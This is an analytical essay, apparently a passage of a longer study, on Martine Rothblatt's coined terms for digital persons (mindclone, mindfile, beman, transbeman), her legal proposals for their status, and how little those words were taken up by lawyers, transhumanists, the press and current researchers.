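Rothblatt's texts are inconsistent about whether a mindclone is the same person as its original. In 2008 she wrote that a new mind-clone would have to learn that it was not who it thought it was. A year later she wrote that it was the same person as its original and always would be. LifeNaut's consent form, as quoted in 2012, refers instead to new, legally independent persons. That wording may be a legal precaution, but someone who stores a mindfile in order to survive would want to know which description Terasem believes.

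The legal scheme in *What If the Mindware Is Buggy* (2010) combines the two. Every software person starts out as a beman, with a birth certificate, and is in its creator's care as a child is in a parent's. For it to become a mindclone in law, the original must swear, after at least a year, that the two share an identity, and a government agency must find that the mindfile and mindware meet its standards. The agency may also require psychologists to vouch for the match after spending perhaps an hour a week with the pair for a year. A beman that doesn't qualify as a mindclone can still become an independent adult.

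For Rothblatt, killing a beman would be a form of murder, but if a certified mindclone malfunctioned badly, its original could end it painlessly without committing murder, because their shared identity would live on. She admits that giving the better copy less protection seems ironic, and compares the difference to that between suicide and infanticide. But a person who commits suicide wants to die, while a mindclone might object. Certification could also remove a mindclone's protection overnight, without any change in its mind. Rothblatt adds that the original and the mindclone may each treat the other as they may treat themselves, so the mindclone could presumably end a badly malfunctioning original on the same terms.

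The 2012 article on revived versions is looser. Rothblatt suggests that the law could either treat someone revived after death as newly born or cancel the death certificate on the ground that the person never died. She thinks the choice should not affect the status of multiple versions. It would affect a widow, who would still be married to the revived man if the certificate were canceled but not, without some further rule, if he were treated as newly born.

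By the time of *Virtually Human*, Rothblatt treated an original and their mindclone as one person but left them a way to separate. The Escapist's *Would You Clone Your Mind to Live Forever?*, a review of the book, describes the two as the same mind in two substrates, with one vote and one jury summons between them. According to the review, Rothblatt also wanted deleting a mindclone to carry the same penalties as abusing a mind in a brain. This seems to retreat from her 2010 scheme, unless she meant only deletion by outsiders.

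Rebecca Hiscott, in *Martine Rothblatt explains the future of mindclones* (2014), reports that a mindclone could divorce the original person and become a separate legal individual if its personality had diverged far enough and psychologists confirmed that it had its own autonomy, empathy and personality. If the relationship resembles marriage, this might happen up to half the time. In 2012, Rothblatt had expected the vast majority of versions to stay together.

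This could work as law, but it doesn't settle who the mindclone is, because marriage joins two people who were already separate. If a mindclone can become somebody else by diverging from the original, Rothblatt was wrong in 2009 to say that the two would always share one identity. The reviewer mentions a harder case that the book raises but doesn't explore, in which the original develops Alzheimer's disease and disagrees with the mindclone about treatment. If they are one person, neither can overrule the other, so a hospital would have to decide which of them to obey.

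### Bemes and the beings made of them

The older terms, built on "beme", draw different distinctions. Rothblatt defined a beme in 2008 as the smallest unit of a person's character, and in her 2010 essay for IEET as the smallest transmissible unit of consciousness. For example, each lasting idea someone has of their mother is a beme, as is each pattern linking such ideas. A person's full set of bemes is a "bemone", by analogy with "genome".

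Rothblatt named bemes by analogy with genes, but the analogy doesn't provide a way to count them. Biologists can locate a gene on a chromosome, whereas nobody has a rule for where one beme ends and the next begins. A love of lasagna could be one beme or fifty. Rothblatt recognized this problem and proposed a Human Bemone Project to list the kinds of mannerism, belief and memory that people have, without trying to record every variation. She expected that only trial and error would show how many bemes a conscious copy needs.

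Rothblatt explained the word "beman" differently in 2006 and 2008, and the two explanations cover different beings. In 2006 she built it from "being" and "human" and applied it to anything with human thought patterns that was alive, whether biologically or electronically. Her examples included *Homo sapiens*, other primates and Mike, the computer in Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*. In 2008 she derived it from "bio-electronic human" and from "beme" plus "human", which excludes other primates.

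Rothblatt also gave "transbeman" a political purpose. At Stanford, Rothblatt (2006) complained that transhumanism sets the enhanced against those left behind, concentrates on eugenics, and gives mainstream society the impression that God is bad. Transbemanism would include everyone in one redefined species and work through "euthenics", the improvement of people's surroundings. Many transhumanists would reject her description of transhumanism, and she softened it herself by calling the two philosophies points on a continuum, one concerned with technological evolution and the other with sociological evolution.

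In the 2008 essay, Rothblatt also denied that transbemans are artificial intelligence. She argued that they are natural minds moved to an artificial host, not imitations of something natural, and suggested calling them "transferred consciousness". A personality built from scratch might qualify as AI, she wrote, though she preferred the term "artificial consciousness" for it. Later in the essay, however, she listed three ways a transbeman could be born, including one in which someone awakens mindware and lets it acquire its own bemes. Nobody's consciousness is transferred in that case, so her denial covers mindclones but not every being she calls a transbeman.

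### Redefining the species

The larger aim of the 2008 essay was to replace *Homo sapiens* with a wider species, *Persona creatus*. Biologists traditionally define a species as organisms that can interbreed. Rothblatt argues that people can now interbreed through bemes in three steps: they copy or blend their characters in a computer, mindware turns the result into a mind, and the law recognizes it as a person. The third step is a problem for the argument because whether two animals can have offspring doesn't depend on the law.

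Her moral arguments are stronger than her biological ones. She argues that if software acts as conscious as we do, it would be unfair to deny its consciousness, and that doing so would repeat what racists did to enslaved Africans. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because slaveholders had every reason to know that the people they owned could suffer, while there is real doubt about whether software can. She also argues that medicine may replace diseased parts of the brain with circuits, leaving no clear line between flesh minds and electronic ones. This is a good point, but a patient with an implant is already human and need not be classed as a new species.

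Rothblatt also argues that a wider definition is worth adopting whether or not machine consciousness is possible. If it is impossible, the definition does no harm and may reduce ethnic tension by drawing attention away from genes. If it is possible, the definition will help to prevent a clash between two kinds of people. But the definition is harmless only if nothing changes except words. Rothblatt wants rights to follow, and people would be worse off if a government gave votes or property to programs that felt nothing. Fairness would also require rights for conscious software even if it belonged to another species, so the case for rights does not depend on the reclassification.

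### Four cases

It is easiest to see how far the words shifted by applying them to particular beings. The table also uses the glossary from Rothblatt's 2013 chapter *Mindclone Technoselves*, which defines a transbeman as a person in transition from human to beman. It defines a beman as a bio-electronic human, or a conscious software mind that identifies as human and shares fundamental human values.

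| Case | 2006 | 2008 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person who keeps photographs and notes on a computer | Beman, like all humans | Transbeman | Transbeman, if keeping files counts as a transition | Human, with the beginnings of a mindfile |
| A copied mind | Beman or transbeman | Transbeman, also "mind-clone" | Mindclone, if experts find a shared identity | Mindclone |
| A chimpanzee | Beman | Neither | Neither | Neither |
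| A chatbot modeled on nobody | Beman, if it has human thought patterns | AI or transbeman, depending on the passage | Beman, if conscious and human in outlook | Beman, if self-aware |

The person with the photographs changes category without doing anything different. In 2008 Rothblatt described such people as mostly flesh and a little computerized, and compared them to a transgender person who is mostly one sex and a little of the other. By that definition, nearly everyone with a phone is a transbeman, so the word can't be used to identify the people whose legal status is in doubt. By 2010 Rothblatt no longer included chimpanzees, and used great apes only as a comparison for bemans whose claim to rights would be difficult to judge.

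According to The Escapist, a beman in the 2014 book is a self-aware digital mind that is not based on any living human, something like a conscious Siri. Its maker would have a parent's duty to raise it to a form of digital adulthood. Someone could write a beman from scratch, or two or more mindclones could produce one together. A mindclone needs no parent because it begins with an adult's memories and shares that adult's legal identity.

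The provision for divorce complicates this division. According to Hiscott, a mindclone that separates from its original becomes a beman, even though its whole character came from a person's mindfile. Two software minds could therefore remember the same childhood, yet one would be a mindclone and the other a beman because only the second had obtained a divorce.

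## How far the words spread

People other than Rothblatt first used her vocabulary at Terasem's annual conference on the law of future persons. The conference takes place on 10 December, International Human Rights Day, and has had three names, which referred to "transhuman persons" in 2005, "transbeman persons" in 2006 and 2007, and "futuristic persons" in 2008. Rothblatt's lecture at the 2005 meeting, *Forms of Transhuman Persons and the Importance of Prior Resolution* (2006), was also about the law of transhuman persons.

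The meeting kept its third name, the Colloquium on the Law of Futuristic Persons. Elizabeth McClellan, then a law student, presented *Out of the Chinese Room, Into the Courtroom* (2011) there in 2010, after it had moved from Florida to Second Life, an online virtual world. The Kurzweil Library's *Colloquium on the Law of Futuristic Persons* (2012) announced another virtual meeting, with room for fifty people.

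No explanation from Terasem for the 2008 change has been found. One likely reason is that readers needed a definition of "transbeman" but not of "futuristic person". A note to Koepsell's printed lecture (2008) credits Rothblatt with coining "transbeman" and gives Terasem's definition of it as a being that claims human rights and obligations but "may be beyond currently accepted notions of legal personhood". The examples are minds on computers, people revived from biostasis (preservation, usually by freezing, in the hope of later revival), and beings whose DNA differs significantly from ours.

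This definition depends on what a being claims and doesn't mention bemes. Read strictly, it leaves out people who are still frozen, since they claim nothing. Yet Rothblatt had published an article in 2007 titled *Why Transbemans in Biostasis are Alive*.

### The guests at the conference

In a 2007 lecture, Max More, a futurist philosopher who later ran the cryonics company Alcor, said that "transhuman" implies a being that started out human. He found "transbeman" useful because it also covers self-aware AIs (More, 2008). He applied the word to uploads, duplicates, revived cryonics patients and "partials", such as a software assistant that expresses only part of someone's personality.

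More also warned that people "reconstructed from mindfiles" might find that they had lost their rights and property. He used "mindfiles" without explaining it or crediting anyone. He credited "beme" to Rothblatt but changed its meaning, treating each memory as a set of bemes, whereas for Rothblatt a single memory can be one beme. His title refers to "the Legal Status of Cyberminds" and contains none of these words.

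Sam Lehman-Wilzig, a political scientist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, seems to have used the word "transbeman" mainly because his hosts did. He had written about robots' legal responsibility twenty-five years earlier, and he updated the subject by adding "or more extensively in our parlance: Transbemans" (Lehman-Wilzig, 2007). His argument worked equally well without the word. He expected artificial beings to acquire human abilities gradually, so he looked for models of partial legal status in ancient societies, which ranked people from semi-gods down to the subhuman. He also expected those at the bottom to struggle for more rights, as people without rights always had.

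Koepsell, a philosopher and attorney, included "The Transbeman Example" in his title, but his argument was about "persons". He wanted an ontology of persons, a structured vocabulary that represents them accurately, like the one biologists have built for genes. He argued that human biology is sufficient to produce a person but not necessary, so a person cannot be defined by biology.

Terasem's archive of its *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* lists four articles with "transbeman" in the title, two from 2007 and one each from 2008 and 2009, and none since. Rothblatt wrote two of them. The last, published in 2009, was a lecture from December 2007, and the editor's introduction to it referred to "transbemans or futuristic persons".

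"Mindfile" appears in the journal's article titles in 2024 and 2025, and "mindware" in a 2025 title. "Mindclone" appears in none, and contributors who wrote about digital doubles called them "cybertwins" or "avatars". Counting titles is a crude measure, since it misses More's article as a use of "transbeman", but titles do show which words authors expected readers to recognize.

Even people at a conference Rothblatt hosted could confuse her terms. Anissimov (2008) summarized the talks for IEET in *Michael Anissimov reports from Colloquium on the Law of Futuristic Persons*. He reported that the lawyer John Dedon cited Rothblatt's concept of bemes and explained them as "digital copies of important brain functions (mindware)". This confuses the contents of a mind with the program that runs them, though the mistake may be Anissimov's rather than Dedon's. Another speaker, the cryonicist Mike Perry,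 talked about "uploading" and "cyber-persons".

### Immigrants from cyberspace

In her own lecture at the 2007 meeting, *Pros and Cons of Corporate Personhood for Transbemans*, Rothblatt (2009) gave what she called an alternative definition of transbemans, as people who "self-identify as bio-electronic humans in transition". She added that everybody is already a bio-electronic human, because billions of people would soon die without the electronics that help supply their food and water.

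She then asked whether transbemans could have the legal personhood of a corporation, which can own property, sue and be sued. She noted that hardly anyone objects to corporations having these rights, though many object when corporations claim human rights such as free speech. Corporate status would also protect a transbeman's makers. If Victor Frankenstein had built his monster as an employee of "FrankenCorp", the company would generally be liable for it instead of him.

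To go further, Rothblatt proposed treating each new transbeman "like an immigrant" from cyberspace. The newcomers could live, work, save and have due process, and those who wanted citizenship could qualify through a "real-life test". Because American states charter corporations but federal law governs naturalization, she expected progressive states to compete for transbemans by offering them corporate status. She thought none of this would happen until somebody demonstrated cyberconsciousness, psychologists developed a certification in the field, and judges set precedents.

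The comparison with immigrants makes the proposal easy to picture, but it assumes that digital beings are persons, which is the hardest point to establish. When a country decides whether to admit an immigrant, it already knows that the immigrant is a person. The comparison also fits badly with Rothblatt's claim that everybody is already bio-electronic, since most of the people that claim describes are citizens of somewhere.

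Rothblatt also described a shortcut that would make the citizenship test unnecessary. Registrars alter birth certificates when a judge orders it, for example after an adoption. She argued that if a judge ordered a certificate for BINA48, with "father unknown, mother unknown", BINA48 would be a natural-born citizen with full rights. But a birth certificate is only evidence of a birth. The Fourteenth Amendment gives citizenship to persons born or naturalized in the United States, so another court could still ask whether BINA48 was a person and whether it had been born.

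### Lawyers outside Terasem

Searches of legal writing on AI personhood and dead people's data have found no author outside Terasem's circle who uses Rothblatt's words independently. This is weak evidence that no such author exists, because search engines cover few books and only some of the text in law journals.

Hubbard's *Do Androids Dream?* (2011) is a better test because he knew Rothblatt's work. He argues that a machine should own itself if it can think and communicate in complex ways, has a sense of self and a plan for its life, and can live in a community with others. He cites Rothblatt for the mock trials and raises questions that she had raised about mindclones, such as whether the law would recognize a copy as the same person as the original. He also asks whether the copy could demand support from the original, as a child can from a parent. But he uses ordinary words for the concept,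 calling the copy a "digital copy" and the process "uploading".

Lawyers writing more recently about conscious copies have also used "upload". A 2021 JURIST commentary on the television series *Upload* considers how the law might deny personhood to "uploaded" minds even if they were as conscious and creative as living people.

Most of the other legal writing found concerns software that imitates someone but is not claimed to be conscious. Jurcys, Kozuka and Fenwick, in *A Private Law Framework for Personal AI Replicas*, discuss "digital duplicates" that emulate a real person's knowledge, personality or way of communicating. They treat these as extensions of a human identity, so they ask about contracts, liability and intellectual property rather than citizenship. *A Right to Be Left Dead*, in the California Law Review, describes a 2022 Louisiana statute that covers "digital replicas". The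 statute lets people block unauthorized commercial use of a person's identity for fifty years after death, which doesn't require the legislature to decide whether a replica feels anything.

The closest legal counterpart to a mindfile is "digital remains". JURIST's *Ghostbots, the Quest for Digital Immortality and the Law* (2022) lists these as including pictures, videos, messages, profiles and locations, which someone could mine to build a "ghostbot" of the dead person. A mindfile may contain the same material, but its owner collected it for that purpose. Digital remains are whatever the person left behind, often on a company's servers, so lawyers have to ask who may use them.

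### Transhumanists and scholars

Transhumanist outlets published Rothblatt's words more readily than they adopted them. IEET published her essays on mindclones, but the Kurzweil Library's 2012 conference announcement contains none of her seven words and describes the subject as "futuristic persons". *Uploading Yourself to the Cloud*, an episode of the podcast Prosthetic Gods by IEET co-founder James Hughes and Nir Eisikovits, lists her book *Virtually Human* in its notes, but its description of the topic uses the phrase "brain uploading".

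The anthropologist Abou Farman attended Terasem's 2007 meeting and wrote about it in *Health beyond the carbon barrier*. He treats "transbemans" as Rothblatt's word rather than his own, adding "as Rothblatt liked to call them". He puts "mindfile" in quotation marks at first, but drops them when he describes how Terasem beams the files into space by satellite. Rothblatt told the meeting that members had "achieved a certain level of immortality" because parts of their mindfiles were already up to five or six light years away.

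Farman may have found "mindfile" easier to adopt because mindfiles existed. He could describe people filling in questionnaires and Terasem transmitting the results, whereas the computer persons at the meeting were characters in a hypothetical case.

Farman doesn't extend the vocabulary to similar projects, however. When Roman Mazurenko died in a car accident, his friend Eugenia Kuyda fed more than eight thousand lines of text into a neural network so that his friends could keep chatting with him. This is close to running software on a mindfile, and Farman notes that her later app, Replika, echoes Rothblatt's and Bainbridge's ideas, but he calls Kuyda's creation "Roman Bot" and an avatar.

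The media scholar Jeffrey Sconce mocks the hope of digital immortality in *The Ghostularity* (2015), published a year after *Virtually Human*, but mentions neither Rothblatt nor Terasem. His targets are Kurzweil, a Russian project called the 2045 Initiative, and the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who proposed slicing a brain thinly enough to map all its connections. Sconce uses the term "whole brain emulation", which suits projects that, unlike Rothblatt's, start from the brain itself.

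### The press and the robot

Reviews and interviews about *Virtually Human* introduced "mindclone" to a wider public, but their writers generally treated the word as Rothblatt's. Hiscott repeats her 2009 definition of mindware almost exactly, with a helpful comparison of its settings to the sliders in editing software. A year later, Nextgov wrote "mind clones" as two words in quotation marks and called Rothblatt's ideas "a bit out there".

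By then, BINA48 was the name of a talking robot that LifeNaut had created and modeled on Bina Rothblatt. Reporters could interview it, which made a better story than a database of personality tests. The Escapist uses the robot to introduce mindclones and bemans, and mentions that it can hold a conversation, make facial gestures and give press interviews. Farman's article describes the fictional computer in the mock trials as based on the robot, but the computer came first, in 2003.

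The robot was a misleading example in one respect, because BINA48 is known largely for its face and a mindclone is software. Hiscott's article introduces mindclones as people in every way "except they don't have a body". Nextgov promised doppelgängers "who look like us, act like us", but looking like someone is no part of Rothblatt's definition. BINA48, which combines a chatbot, a face and information about one woman, is not a mindclone by that definition, because the mindware to make one does not exist.

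### Words in use now

Few people outside Terasem seem to use the words today. A news search for "mindclone", "mindfile", Rothblatt's name and BINA48 led to *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), a feature from MIT Technology Review that ChinaTechNews reposted in October. It refers to "uploading our memories to the cloud" and uses its own term, "mind savers", for the people working on such projects. A search of research preprints from 2025 onward for "mindfile", "mindclone", Rothblatt and Terasem led mostly to papers about similar software under other names.

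Search engines return near matches when they find few exact ones, so these results are mild evidence that the words are rare, but not proof that nobody uses them. Apart from Terasem's LifeNaut site, the searches found no company that calls its product a mindfile or a mindclone, though they could easily have missed a small firm's website.

| Current word | What it names | How it differs from Rothblatt's nearest word |
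|---|---|---|
| Upload, whole brain emulation | A mind copied from a brain, usually by scanning it | A mindclone comes from records of what a person said and did |
| Digital twin | A virtual model of a machine, a patient or a person | A mindclone must think and feel |
| AI clone, digital clone | Software trained on one person's data | A mindclone must copy the whole character, not selected traits |
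| Griefbot, deathbot, deadbot, ghostbot | A chatbot or avatar of someone who has died | A mindclone can exist while the original is alive |
| Digital mind | A computer system capable of experience | Cyberconsciousness also requires autonomy and empathy |

"Digital twin" has the widest range of meanings of these terms. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) traces it to industrial engineering, where a twin is a virtual counterpart that helps engineers control a complex system. Medical researchers now use it for models that help predict a patient's illness. Potter (2026), in *An 'AI afterlife' is now a real option*, uses it for a double that could talk to your family after your death. Engineers judge an engine's twin by whether its predictions are right, without asking whether it is the same engine.

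Many "clones" are designed to copy only part of a person. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) describes "digital thought clones", which reproduce how a consumer makes decisions so that advertisers can target that person, and "mimetic models", which predict one person's actions in a limited domain. In *Clones in the Machine*, Brooke (2025) objects that researchers build digital clones from people's online histories without their consent. Rothblatt mostly imagined people who wanted to be copied, so for her the main danger was that others would deny the copy its rights.

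The terms for software copies of the dead describe what the software does for the living. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* (Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe, 2026) uses "deadbot", while *From bones to bytes* (Cunneen, Anand-Finn and colleagues, 2025) uses "posthumous digital human twins". A griefbot need not feel anything, but Rothblatt wanted a mindclone to continue the dead person's life.

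Some researchers still discuss that larger ambition. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers "avatars" that would pursue a dead person's goals. These might be uploads or systems trained on data from the person's life. The second kind is effectively a mindfile with software to run it, though it isn't called that. The paper's examples include Replika and HereAfter AI, which it calls rudimentary.

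"Digital mind" is now largely used where "cyberconsciousness" might have been. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) defines digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience, and the experts it surveyed gave a median probability of 90 percent that they are possible in principle. This lends some support to Rothblatt's general premise, but the question covered any conscious computer, so an expert could be certain that one is possible and still doubt that anyone could rebuild a particular person from photographs and questionnaires.

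The closest current idea to a mindclone may be the "personality clone" in *Identity from the Outside* (2026). According to that paper, the best clone changes as the original would have changed, rather than staying identical, with the "same climate, different weather". Rothblatt treated divergence mainly as something to limit by synchronizing the two minds, or as grounds for a divorce, whereas the paper treats the right kind of divergence as a sign of a good copy. The paper also warns that making a griefbot more faithful makes it "hard to disbelieve", which may not be good for the person grieving.
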